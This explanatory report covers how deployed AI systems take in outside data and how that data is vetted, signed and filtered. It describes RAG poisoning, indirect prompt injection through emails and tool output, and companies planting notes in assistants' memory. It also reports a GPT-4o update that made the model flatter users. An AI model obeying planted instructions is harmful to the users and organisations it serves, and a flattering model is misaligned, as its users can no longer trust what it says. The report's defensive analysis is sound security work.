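# Policies for ingesting external and real-time data into AI systems: access, filtering and use controls

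## How outside data reaches a deployed AI system and how it fails

External data is data that a deployed AI system uses but that its operator neither wrote nor controls at its source. A shop's sales forecast may use a weather agency's readings, and a bank's chatbot may use web pages written by strangers. Ingestion means taking such data into a system, whether the system uses it for one answer, stores it or learns from it. A feed is a source that keeps sending new data, such as a stream of prices or a news wire. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for its own purposes, and it is often a different company from the one that developed the model.

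An ingestion policy is the deployer's set of rules for handling outside data. It specifies which sources the system may read, what checks their data must pass, what actions the data may trigger, and who monitors the sources in case they become unreliable. The right rules depend a good deal on how the data enters the system.

### The routes in

The simplest route is a numeric feed into a predictive model, which is trained on past numbers and uses new ones to produce a forecast, a price or an alarm. On 15 April 2026, the temperature reading from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, which supplies this kind of data, climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The betting site Polymarket used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Météo-France,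 the national forecasting agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed the cause. Neither account mentions an AI model. But Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the jump, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance that pays out when the weather meets a set condition, with no proof of loss. A model that priced those policies could easily have accepted the 21.9°C reading as normal.

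A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a document store, from which the system fetches passages to give the model along with the question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too, finds the nearest chunks and re-ranks them. The generator, the language model itself, then receives the best few chunks and the question in a single prompt. For example, an airline's service assistant might look up the baggage rules of partner airlines. The partners write the rules, the airline stores them, and the assistant repeats them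 to passengers.

Live search fetches web results when a user asks a question, rather than drawing on a stored collection. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested it in early 2026 by publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, he wrote in an article that the Namibian Sun republished. His site does not get much traffic, he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the episode as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). The fake page probably had little competition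 on its subject, which made it easier to get the false ranking into AI answers.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending mail or changing records. Connectors link it to mailboxes, calendars and databases. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's prompt, even if an outsider wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that a tool can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model. Its example is a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

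Many assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to those notes. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, which were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. The prompts were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. How often the attempts worked varied by assistant and over time.

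User feedback used in retraining is the slowest route for outside data, but it changes the model most deeply. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards. Training makes high-reward responses more likely, and users sometimes prefer agreement. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI believes that the clicks, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. This failure involved no attacker, but *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how one could exploit the same kind of feedback. With ordinary user access and only hundreds of examples, the researchers produced lasting changes in a model's behaviour, even when they diluted their votes with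 benign feedback.

### What stays behind, and how fast it can go

These routes differ in how long their effects last. A search result affects one answer, while a document in a RAG store or a note in an assistant's memory affects every later answer that draws on it. Feedback changes the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), after which there is no separate item to find and delete.

| Route | Where the data ends up | How to undo it | How fast |
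|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric feed | One forecast or decision | Switch to another source | Seconds for the input; the decision may be final |
| Document store (RAG) | Chunks and vectors in an index | Delete the document and every chunk from it | Minutes to hours, given a record of which chunks came from where |
| Live search | One answer and the rest of that conversation | Block the page and ask again | At once for the next question |
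| Tools and connectors | One answer, plus whatever the agent did | Cut the connection; reverse the actions by hand | At once for the connection; a payment may never come back |
| Stored memory | Notes that later conversations reuse | View the entry and delete it | Minutes, once somebody looks |
| User feedback | The model's parameters | Restore an earlier version | About 24 hours at OpenAI |

Of the cases above, only OpenAI's has a recorded repair time. The other repair times are rough estimates based on where the data is stored, and they leave out the slow part, noticing the problem. OpenAI finished releasing its update on Friday 25 April 2025, was sure of the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and began the full rollback on Monday. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a different airport's station on 19 April, thirteen days after the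 first odd spike. A user whose assistant has stored a planted note may never think to open the settings page that lists it.

OpenAI could also roll back the update because it had kept the previous version. A deployer that overwrites its old model each time it retrains must train again on cleaner data. Even with a saved copy, a rollback can remove useful changes. The same GPT-4o update included work on memory and fresher data, which was lost when OpenAI restored the previous version. The difficulty of undoing training is a good reason to be stricter about feedback than about search results. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model, under the same security standards as the original training data.

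### How the data goes wrong

Some data is wrong by accident, even though the source may usually be reliable. For example, a partner airline types 32 kilograms instead of 23, and the assistant passes the error on to passengers. The NSA guidance also includes duplicates in this category, since many copies of the same record in a training set can skew a model even if the record is true.

Poisoning means deliberately planting false or harmful data where an AI system will read it or learn from it. Germain's hot-dog page is a harmless example. An attacker can poison a RAG system without altering the model, but Mu and colleagues explain that the planted text must meet two conditions. It must resemble the target question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and it must be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. A text that fails either condition has no effect,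 so the number of planted documents is a poor measure of danger.

In indirect prompt injection, the external data contains instructions, and a language model may follow them as if its user had given them. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, hidden text in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such text need not contain any false statements, so fact-checking would not help. Microsoft's buttons are a borderline case because the user's own click puts the instruction in the user's input box, which gives the assistant even less reason to doubt it.

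Data can also be out of date, which is easy to miss because stale statements often come from good sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compared answers that models took from search snippets, the short extracts on a results page, with answers that cited an opened page. On sports questions, the open models gave stale answers 20.2% of the time from snippets alone (53 of 262) and 2.1% of the time with an opened page (1 of 48). The gap is wide, but the second group is small, and models may have opened pages more often for easier questions.

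Drift is a change over time in the input data, or in its relation to the right answer, that makes a model less accurate. The NSA guidance gives the example of a supplier that switches a field from miles to kilometres. The new numbers are correct, but a model trained on miles misreads them. The relation can also change while the data stays accurate. After a merger, for example, staff open files they never opened before, and a security model may mistake the new pattern for an attack. The agencies call this decay natural and expected, and statisticians have formulas to measure how far a set of inputs has shifted.

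### Why real-time data is harder to check

A deployer that downloads a fixed dataset can spend a month inspecting it. It can also compute a hash, a short code derived from the contents, and compare it at every later download, as the NSA guidance recommends. If anyone has altered the file, the codes will differ. This check needs a settled version to compare against, which a live page doesn't have. The page's owner may legitimately rewrite it entirely between visits, so even a large change is not evidence of tampering. The problem is greater for a feed, because each reading replaces the last and the deployer uses the feed to get new readings.

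Live data also leaves little time for checking. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the Charles de Gaulle readings for take-offs and landings, The Straits Times reported. A temperature quarantined for an hour (held back from use until someone has checked it) is of no use to them. The whole surge of 15 April took 12 minutes. Any check on such a feed has to be automatic and nearly instant, so in practice it can test only for problems somebody thought of in advance.

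The hardest part of checking real-time data is that the right answer isn't available yet. A forecast of tomorrow's sales can be checked tomorrow, but when one outlet reports an explosion, a second account may not appear for some time. At the airport, a jump of five degrees could have come from odd weather, a faulty sensor or, as hobbyists speculated on a forum, a battery-powered hairdryer. Hallali had a clue because the humidity plunged at about the same time, but he knew the station well and was looking. The formal inspection came afterwards, and Kennedy and colleagues report that one bettor had already won $14,000 on the earlier spike of 6 April.

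### What the risk buys

Organisations accept these difficulties because a model without outside data lacks information about anything that happened after its training, and about the deployer's own suppliers, prices and local rules. If a user asks about either, the model may well give a plausible but false answer.

Fresh data improves accuracy substantially where researchers have measured it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on the same questions about US and Canadian news over 14 days, with web search on and off. The chatbots answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly with search and about 57% without it. xAI's Grok 4 made 0.8 errors a day with search and 12.2 without it. The researchers chose events too recent for the models' training, so this is close to the best case for search. A gain of 30 or 40 percentage points is unlikely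 on questions whose answers have not changed in a decade, but this is the relevant case for deployers whose users ask about this week's events.

Few deployers will give that up, so the disagreement is over which control to emphasize. Official guidance mostly recommends using several together. One option is to vet the source, and the NSA guidance advises using only authoritative sources as far as possible. Another is to let the system read widely and filter the content, as Microsoft does when it screens its assistants' input for known patterns of prompt injection. A third is to assume some bad data will get through and limit how the system can use it, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. The last is to monitor inputs and outputs for change and keep an earlier version ready, as OpenAI had when it needed one.

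## The case for admitting only vetted sources

Source vetting means checking a source against set criteria before a system may read it, and again at intervals. Sources that pass go on an allowlist, and the system may read only those sources. Supporters argue that vetting sources takes less work than checking every item, and that data which never enters the system can't do harm.

Vetting a source can cost less than checking each item it sends, because one judgement covers everything from that source until the next review. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They paid reviewers about €10.45 for each answer checked, sources included, or about €5,800 for the study's 551 evaluations. Suppose that vetting a weather feed takes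 a week of somebody's time and costs €2,000. At €10.45 per reading, vetting becomes cheaper than human checking at the 192nd reading, which a station that reports every minute reaches in a little over three hours. In practice, a deployer would check temperatures with an automatic filter instead of human reviewers. Filters cost far less per item, so the cost argument for vetting is much weaker against them.

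The prevention argument is stronger. A filter has to recognise each new trick, but if the system never fetches the page, the attacker's wording makes no difference and no one has to find and delete the bad data later. In guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, and that avoiding unknown sources is a simple but effective step. Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) lists unverified sources among the causes of poor data and advises that building in quality at the design stage lowers total costs. Neither document offers measurements.

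The Icelandic study offers evidence for admitting only vetted sources. In the study, a service answered 287 questions about Iceland's 2026 referendum on EU talks twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from open web search. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked (65 of 187) and in 6% of the answers from the vetted articles (16 of 262). The two rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag the vetted articles only for being out of date. But the web rate is high by itself, and 87 of the 110 flags on web sources were for untrustworthiness. The flagged sources were also hard to spot from the answers. Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse at addressing the question or reading well, although reviewers judged fewer of them publishable (47% against 81%).

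The model answered far fewer questions with the vetted articles, 48.5% against 91.5%, partly because the articles date from 2011 to 2013. When it failed to answer a question from these articles, it stated about 87% of the time that the material was insufficient. A public information service can tolerate unanswered questions more easily than a company whose customers want an immediate answer.

### What the May 2025 guidance recommends

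The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. When the NSA (2025) announced it on 22 May, it specifically named defence bodies and their contractors as readers, but most of the advice applies to any organisation that runs AI on external data.

The agencies want deployers to use authoritative sources where possible and to strongly consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certification has limited value because a supplier can honestly certify data without knowing that someone has poisoned it. The deployer should therefore also inspect a dataset before ingesting it, refuse to store anything suspicious, and sign the accepted version.

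The next aim is to make tampering visible. Hashes reveal whether data changed in storage or transit, and each person who revises the data signs the revision. A provenance log records where the data came from and every later change. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the deployer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies' strictest guidance concerns data from the web. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after somebody compiles the list. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets, and as little as $60 for some. Web-crawled data is riskier still, because it has no curator and no original version to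 compare against. The agencies therefore advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists. This advice covers datasets, but live search tools read the same kinds of pages, so small deployers have reason to be just as careful with search.

### A vetting procedure

An insurer whose policies pay out when the temperature passes a set level might want to admit a weather feed. Its reviewer could work through these questions in order, and most of them apply equally to a news site or a supplier's documents.

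1. Who owns the source, and what does the owner gain from what it publishes? *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a vendor's product comparison may be perfectly accurate and still mislead, if the AI system presents it as independent. The paper's framework can pass a page, add context, exclude it or send it for review, without labelling the publisher for good. The paper did not test whether this improves the answers. For the insurer, the main worry would be a feed owned by somebody who also holds its policies.

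2. Who can write to it? The answer includes members of the public who contribute to a site, and anyone who can physically reach a sensor. In Iceland, reviewers flagged the mainstream news portal Vísir eight times, but Einarsson and colleagues found that every flag for untrustworthiness fell on an opinion piece from the public, which the site keeps apart from its news. A reviewer could approve the news section and leave out the opinion section.

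3. How does it correct errors? A good source marks a correction as a correction and keeps the original value on record. The insurer also needs to know how long corrections usually take, because it may already have paid out on the wrong reading.

4. How does it announce changes? The reviewer should ask how much notice the source gives before it changes units, renames a field or moves a station to a sunnier spot, and whether it offers a test version of any new format.

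5. How fresh is it? What counts is the age of the measurement, which can be much greater than the time since the last download. A feed can send hourly updates that all repeat yesterday's figure. Each item therefore needs its own time of measurement, and the insurer has to decide how old a reading may be before the system ignores it.

6. What happens when it fails? Some feeds repeat the last value when a sensor breaks, and others send a zero, which is a believable temperature in January. An explicit error message is much safer. The insurer should decide in advance whether to switch to another approved station, stop paying automatically or call a person, and then disconnect the feed once to see whether the plan works.

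7. When does somebody review it again? A yearly date is a reasonable start, but a sale, a new web address or an incident should bring the review forward. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that control of a supplier may change over time. Expired domains are the extreme case, since an allowlist stores the address and a new owner inherits the approval.

The reviewer then records who approved the source, for which uses and until when. Approval for one use shouldn't carry over to another, because a site good enough for answering a customer's question may not be good enough for retraining a model.

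The system also has to follow the list. Einarsson and colleagues asked a model the same questions with and without a prompt that listed trusted sites and told it to prefer them. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the prompt and 12% without it. Unlisted sites aren't necessarily bad, but the prompt failed as an access rule because about four in five citations still went to them.

The software that fetches pages should enforce the allowlist, so that the model cannot read unlisted sites. A link may redirect to a different site, so the software has to check the final address too. An allowlist entry that covers every subdomain may admit unvetted authors, because blogging platforms often give each user a subdomain.

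### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash reveals a changed file because the function that computes it always gives the same fixed-length code for the same data. Adding up the digits would make a very poor hash, since baggage allowances of 23 and 32 kilograms would both give 5. Cryptographic hash functions scramble the data so thoroughly that changing one character gives an unpredictably different code, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same code. The widely used SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes.

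The expected hash has to come from somewhere an attacker can't reach. Someone who has taken over a supplier's website can replace both the file and the hash posted beside it so that the two match.

A digital signature gets round this with a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. RSA, one of the older methods, shows the arithmetic, here with absurdly small numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the 23-kilogram rule, whose toy hash is 5, the supplier raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The deployer raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the same as the hash of the rule it received, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed 23 to 24, the hash would be 6 and the check would fail.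 (A change to 32 would pass, so a signature is only as good as its hash.)

Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key can make one. An attacker could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which today's computers can't feasibly factor. A large quantum computer could, so the NSA guidance recommends newer methods based on different mathematics. It also encourages using certificate authorities, which vouch that a public key belongs to the supplier.

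A hash or signature cannot show that data is true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that these checks compare the data with what the source published, so they miss anything that went wrong before publication.

### Signing a live feed

A live feed has no fixed version to hash in advance, so the source has to sign each message as it sends it. The signature travels with the message, so the recipient can verify the source even if the feed passes through a reseller. An encrypted web connection is not a full substitute, because in that case it proves only that the data came from the reseller.

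A signature alone does not prevent a replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later with its signature still valid. The usual defence is to put a timestamp and a sequence number inside the signed part of the message. The 2025 guidance does not discuss this defence, as its advice on signatures concerns training data, but the technique is standard in computer security.

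Suppose the insurer's policy pays out above 30°C, and its system accepts a message only if the signature is valid, its message number is higher than the last one accepted, and its timestamp is no more than two minutes old. The afternoon has been hot but is cooling, and somebody who can interfere with the connection wants the system to record more hot readings.

| Arrives | Number | Timestamp | Reading | Signature | Result |
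|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:02 | 4117 | 14:00:00 | 30.2°C | Valid | Accept |
| 14:01:02 | 4118 | 14:01:00 | 29.8°C | Valid | Accept |
| 14:01:30 | 4117 | 14:00:00 | 30.2°C | Valid | Reject: number already used |
| 14:07:00 | 4119 | 14:02:00 | 30.1°C | Valid | Reject: five minutes old |

The replayed message is only 90 seconds old, so it is within the time limit, but its number has already been used. The delayed message has the right number, because the attacker has blocked everything else since 14:01, but its timestamp is too old. Changing either field would break the signature.

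The attacker could also block the feed altogether and leave the system relying on its last reading. The insurer therefore needs a timer that marks a reading as expired if nothing newer arrives. But strict limits will also make the system discard genuine messages that a slow network delivers late, and a badly set clock at the station could make the system reject everything. If somebody warms the sensor itself, the station will still sign the false reading.

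### Provenance logs and content credentials

When bad data gets through, the deployer needs to know where it came from and what it affected. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only log, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones unnoticed. Each entry commonly includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry, which makes the change easy to detect. With this log, a deployer that discovers a poisoned document can trace its supplier and look for everything else that supplier sent.

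Content credentials do a similar job for a single photo, video or document. They are signed records, attached to the file, of who made it, what tools they used and how they edited it. The agencies recommend them for tracking provenance, but say they can't show whether the content is true. For example, a signed photo of a flooded street may be authentic but five years old, so it wouldn't show whether the street is flooded now.

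*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offered cryptographic provenance for the document collections their RAG tools search. The tools return links to sources, but the model writes the citations itself, and nothing in the system proves that a cited document supports the sentence beside it. A deployer can keep its own log of the documents the system retrieved and the passages it gave the model. If something goes wrong, that log is much better evidence than the citations.

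### Similar controls from FINOS and RAND

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, publishes a catalogue of controls for financial firms. One of them, *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, requires explicit approval and documented provenance for every source used in training or RAG, and bans data from unvetted sources in production systems. In one way this is stricter than the 2025 guidance, which recommends authoritative sources only as far as possible. Read literally, the ban would rule out open web search in any live product. The text is still in development, so the wording may change.

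In addition to source approval, FINOS's *Data Quality and Classification* requires checks for accuracy, completeness, freshness and bias, and quarantine for data that fails them. Separate FINOS controls require firms to check ingested data for malicious or sensitive content and to link RAG answers to the source document. A model can still give a bad answer from good documents. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns that a model mixes what it retrieves with what it learned in training, and that no reliable method restricts it to the retrieved facts.

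*Data Provenance*, from the American research organisation RAND, covers much of the same material. It recommends filters that let only vetted documents reach the model, along with hashes, signatures and certificates. It also suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts, institutional affiliation and topic match. Topic match is a poor guide to trust, because successful planted documents also match the topic closely. The paper relies heavily on material from companies, including some that sell such tools, and gives no test results for the scores.

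### Who decides which websites to trust?

The first recommendation in the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is to use authoritative sources. For web-crawled datasets, however, they call "notional determinations of which domains to trust" ad hoc and insufficient, and recommend relying on agreement among many sites instead.

Scale is part of the difference. A reviewer can ask a weather agency seven questions, but nobody can ask the operators of the millions of sites in a web crawl. Listing sources because their names sound respectable is little more than guesswork. Written criteria and a named reviewer make the decision less ad hoc, at least when a deployer picks sources one at a time.

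Live search falls somewhere in between. The Icelandic reviewers checked 187 web answers, which cited 442 different pages. Einarsson and colleagues had not vetted each site on their trusted list. They took the list from a referendum fact-checking project that uses language models, and reviewers flagged 10% of the citations to that project's site. The researchers also worry that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is uncomfortable for a public body during a referendum.

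An insurer that uses four weather feeds can and should vet each one properly. A deployer that offers general web search will probably rely on someone else's list for most sites, and it should find out how that list was made before using it in place of its own vetting.

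## The case for reading widely and filtering the content

An allowlist covers the questions that people foresaw when they wrote it. If there is an explosion tomorrow, the best early account may come from a local paper that the deployer has never heard of and so could not have vetted. Niche questions raise the same difficulty. In the Icelandic study, vetted articles left many questions unanswered even though the subject, a national referendum, was not obscure.

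A source's record is also only a rough guide to the quality of any single item, so it makes sense to judge the item itself. The weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport would pass almost any review, yet it sent the suspect reading of 21.9°C. The forum where hobbyists speculated about a hairdryer would probably fail the same review, although its users had good reason to be suspicious.

Much of the research on filtering starts from web search, where a system reads whatever ranks well. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top-ranked sites. The aim is then to get a correct answer from results that include a few bad ones.

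### Checks on numbers

The simplest filters check a reading's format. A temperature should arrive as a number, in the agreed unit, with a station code and a time that isn't in the future. A range check then rejects impossible values, such as 219°C from a lost decimal point. The limits have to fit the place and season, because 30°C is normal in Paris in July but implausible in January.

A reading of 21.9°C in April would pass all of these checks. A rate check, which compares each reading with earlier ones, would probably have stopped the airport's five-degree jump with a limit of 3°C in ten minutes. Checking related measurements also helps, as when Hallali noticed the plunge in humidity. A test for too little change can catch a feed that repeats exactly the same value for hours, since a working thermometer's readings nearly always vary a little.

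Rules that reject rapid temperature changes take almost no time to run, so they suit live data. But they can reject accurate readings, because a passing front sometimes changes the temperature just as fast. They would also miss a small, slow manipulation.

### Scores for sources and documents

Reputation scores keep some of the benefit of vetting sources without a fixed list. The retriever ranks a doubtful site lower instead of excluding it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, gives the example of RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to the score that decides which passages the model receives. Evidence of authority can come from links on other pages or a trained model's estimate.

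When a system gives higher-ranked search results more weight, the effect of an attack can depend heavily on which result contains it. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 50 search results 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the top result had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. The system drew 20 pairs of results at random by weight. On average the top result came up four times, while the last had roughly a 2% chance of coming up at all. With Mistral-7B, a small open language model, the system answered 72% of questions about current events correctly when there was no attack. Accuracy was still 72% with an instruction planted in the last result, but fell to 54% with one planted in the first.

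Weighting sources by reputation gives more influence to an attacker who reaches the top of the search results. Xiang and colleagues declined to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, although three of them later helped to write *ReliabilityRAG*. Shen and colleagues reply that search engines have spent more than two decades making the top places hard for attackers to reach. That is a fair answer for popular questions but a much weaker one for niche questions, as Germain's hot-dog ranking showed.

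Anomaly detection flags documents that look unlike the rest of the collection, regardless of reputation. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words in a text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the average negative natural logarithm of each word's probability. The score is 2.3 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, and 6.9 if the probability is 1 in 1,000.

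Their filter, RAGuard, splits each text in two and scores the fluency of each half, because planted text often has one fluent half and one clumsy half, a difference that an overall average would hide. To set the limits, the researchers score 1,000 random texts from the same store. They flag a new text if the gap between its halves falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of that range, or if its worse half falls in the least fluent 2.5%. They also flag texts that match the question unusually closely, as planted text tends to. The system fetches 15 texts instead of the usual five, so that enough should remain after filtering.

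It is sensible to base the limits on the deployer's own document store, because prose that is normal in a collection of contracts looks odd among news stories. But some clean documents also look odd, such as a table of part numbers. Attackers can also write fluent text, which weakens filters of this kind, according to *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026).

Classifiers learn from labelled examples of good and bad text. A simple spam filter multiplies odds. Suppose 1 page in 100 is spam, and the phrase "best price guaranteed" appears on 20% of spam pages and 2% of clean ones. Finding the phrase multiplies the odds of spam by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. A second phrase with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 50%, provided the two phrases don't tend to appear together. Modern classifiers learn subtler patterns than single phrases, but they still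 produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be for a page to be flagged.

Other classifiers look for embedded instructions, such as a sentence in a supplier's brochure that tells any AI assistant to recommend the supplier. Cui and Liu describe one called Instruct-Detector, which uses signals from a language model to find hidden instructions and discards documents that contain them. Its developers also outlined a way to divide a document into smaller and smaller pieces, so that the system can remove the instruction and keep the rest. False alarms are a particular problem because a harmless text, such as a security manual that quotes an attack, can contain the same words as the attack. PIGuard, another classifier, rechecks individual words to avoid flagging a text merely because it contains a suspicious term.

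### Agreement among several sources

None of these filters can determine whether a plausible, well-written claim is true. Comparing the claim with other sources is a better, though imperfect, check. For numbers, the usual method is to take the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. If five nearby stations report 16.8, 16.9, 17.1, 17.4 and 21.9°C, the mean is 18.0°C but the median is 17.1°C. Even if the false 21.9°C reading were 50°C, the median would stay the same.

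For claims in text, the equivalent is a majority vote among sources. Suppose each of five independent sources has a 0.1 chance of carrying a planted claim. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, so the chance that exactly three carry it is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.0081. The chance is 0.00045 for exactly four and 0.00001 for all five. A majority would therefore carry the planted claim with a probability of 0.00856, or about once in 117 cases. This assumes all the poisoned sources carry the same false claim. Accidental errors seldom match, so a majority vote protects even better against them.

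But if all five sources copy one origin, the chance is 0.1, nearly twelve times higher. Partial copying does more harm than one might expect.

| Sources out of five that copy the same origin | Chance that a majority carries the planted claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Two | 2.8% |
| Three, four or five | 10% |

Once three sources share an origin, that origin determines the majority, whatever the independent sources report. A common example is three news sites reprinting the same agency story. The Namibian Sun republished Germain's own article about the hot-dog experiment, so a system that found both copies would still have only one independent source.

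A deployer should therefore count original sources instead of pages. Agency credits, identical wording, shared mistakes and publication times a few minutes apart all suggest copying. A thorough rewrite removes most of these clues, and language models have made rewriting very easy. For numeric feeds, the deployer can ask each supplier where its readings come from, since five resellers may all buy from the same station.

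Checking for agreement also requires enough sources to compare. Cheng and colleagues found that most questions in one of their test collections had no more than five relevant clean texts. A breaking story may have only one. This weakens the case for reading widely, because there is least to cross-check on breaking news and niche questions, where an allowlist does worst. Even when there are many sources, most can be out of date, so the first site to publish a correction will be outvoted until enough others update.

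### Answering from each passage and then voting

Ordinary RAG puts all the passages in one prompt, so an instruction in one passage can affect how the model uses the others. Xiang and colleagues designed a defence called RobustRAG to prevent this. In its basic form, the model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

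In a multiple-choice question with ten passages, seven might lead to the right answer, two to a rival, and one to "I don't know". Each time an attacker alters a passage so that its vote moves from the right answer to the rival, the lead shrinks by two. The count goes from 7–2 to 6–3, then 5–4, then 4–5, so the attacker must alter three passages to change the result. In general, with *a* passages for the right answer and *b* for the rival, altering *m* passages cannot change the result if *m* is less than (*a* − *b*)/2, which is 2.5 here.

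Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds passages, which push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The answer is then safe if its lead among the remaining original passages is larger than the number added. Suppose two new passages push out two that supported the right answer, leaving five votes to two. That lead of three is enough against two additions. Three additions could leave four votes to two, and a lead of two would not be enough.

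Free-text replies are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each reply and keeps those that appear often enough. With the default settings for short answers and ten usable replies, a keyword has to appear in two of them. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. One planted passage can't add a new keyword by itself, but two that agree can, and the model then has to choose between the true keyword and the false one.

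The researchers tested the method on 100 questions about current events, with one planted passage among ten. Using the keyword version, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack. The researchers could certify that 38% of the answers would stay correct even in the worst case, whatever the attacker wrote in the planted passage. Under an actual injection attack, the system still answered 72% correctly, compared with 5% for ordinary RAG. The certified share fell to zero when half the passages were malicious. Across the speed tests, the defences took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

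RobustRAG suits questions that one passage can answer. If one page gives a price in dollars and another gives the exchange rate, neither page alone is enough to work out the price in euros. RobustRAG can put several passages in each group to handle such questions, but this leaves fewer votes, so a single bad passage spoils a larger share of them.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Reducing passages to keywords also loses detail, which matters in long answers. Shen and colleagues keep whole documents instead. Their system answers the question from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which means 45 comparisons for ten documents. The system then gives the language model the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it uses the one with higher-ranked documents. For 20 documents there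 are only about a million possible groups, which an ordinary computer can check in milliseconds.

This worked much better for writing short biographies. Using Llama3.2-3B, another small model, the system scored 73 out of 100 with no attack, against 56 for RobustRAG and 72.6 for ordinary RAG. The mathematical guarantee is narrower and covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents. It also requires a large number of documents and a comparison model that makes few mistakes. The one Shen and colleagues used scored 70.2% on a test of deliberately difficult contradictions. A planted document that gives the right answer but causes some other harm would also pass, because there is no contradiction to find.

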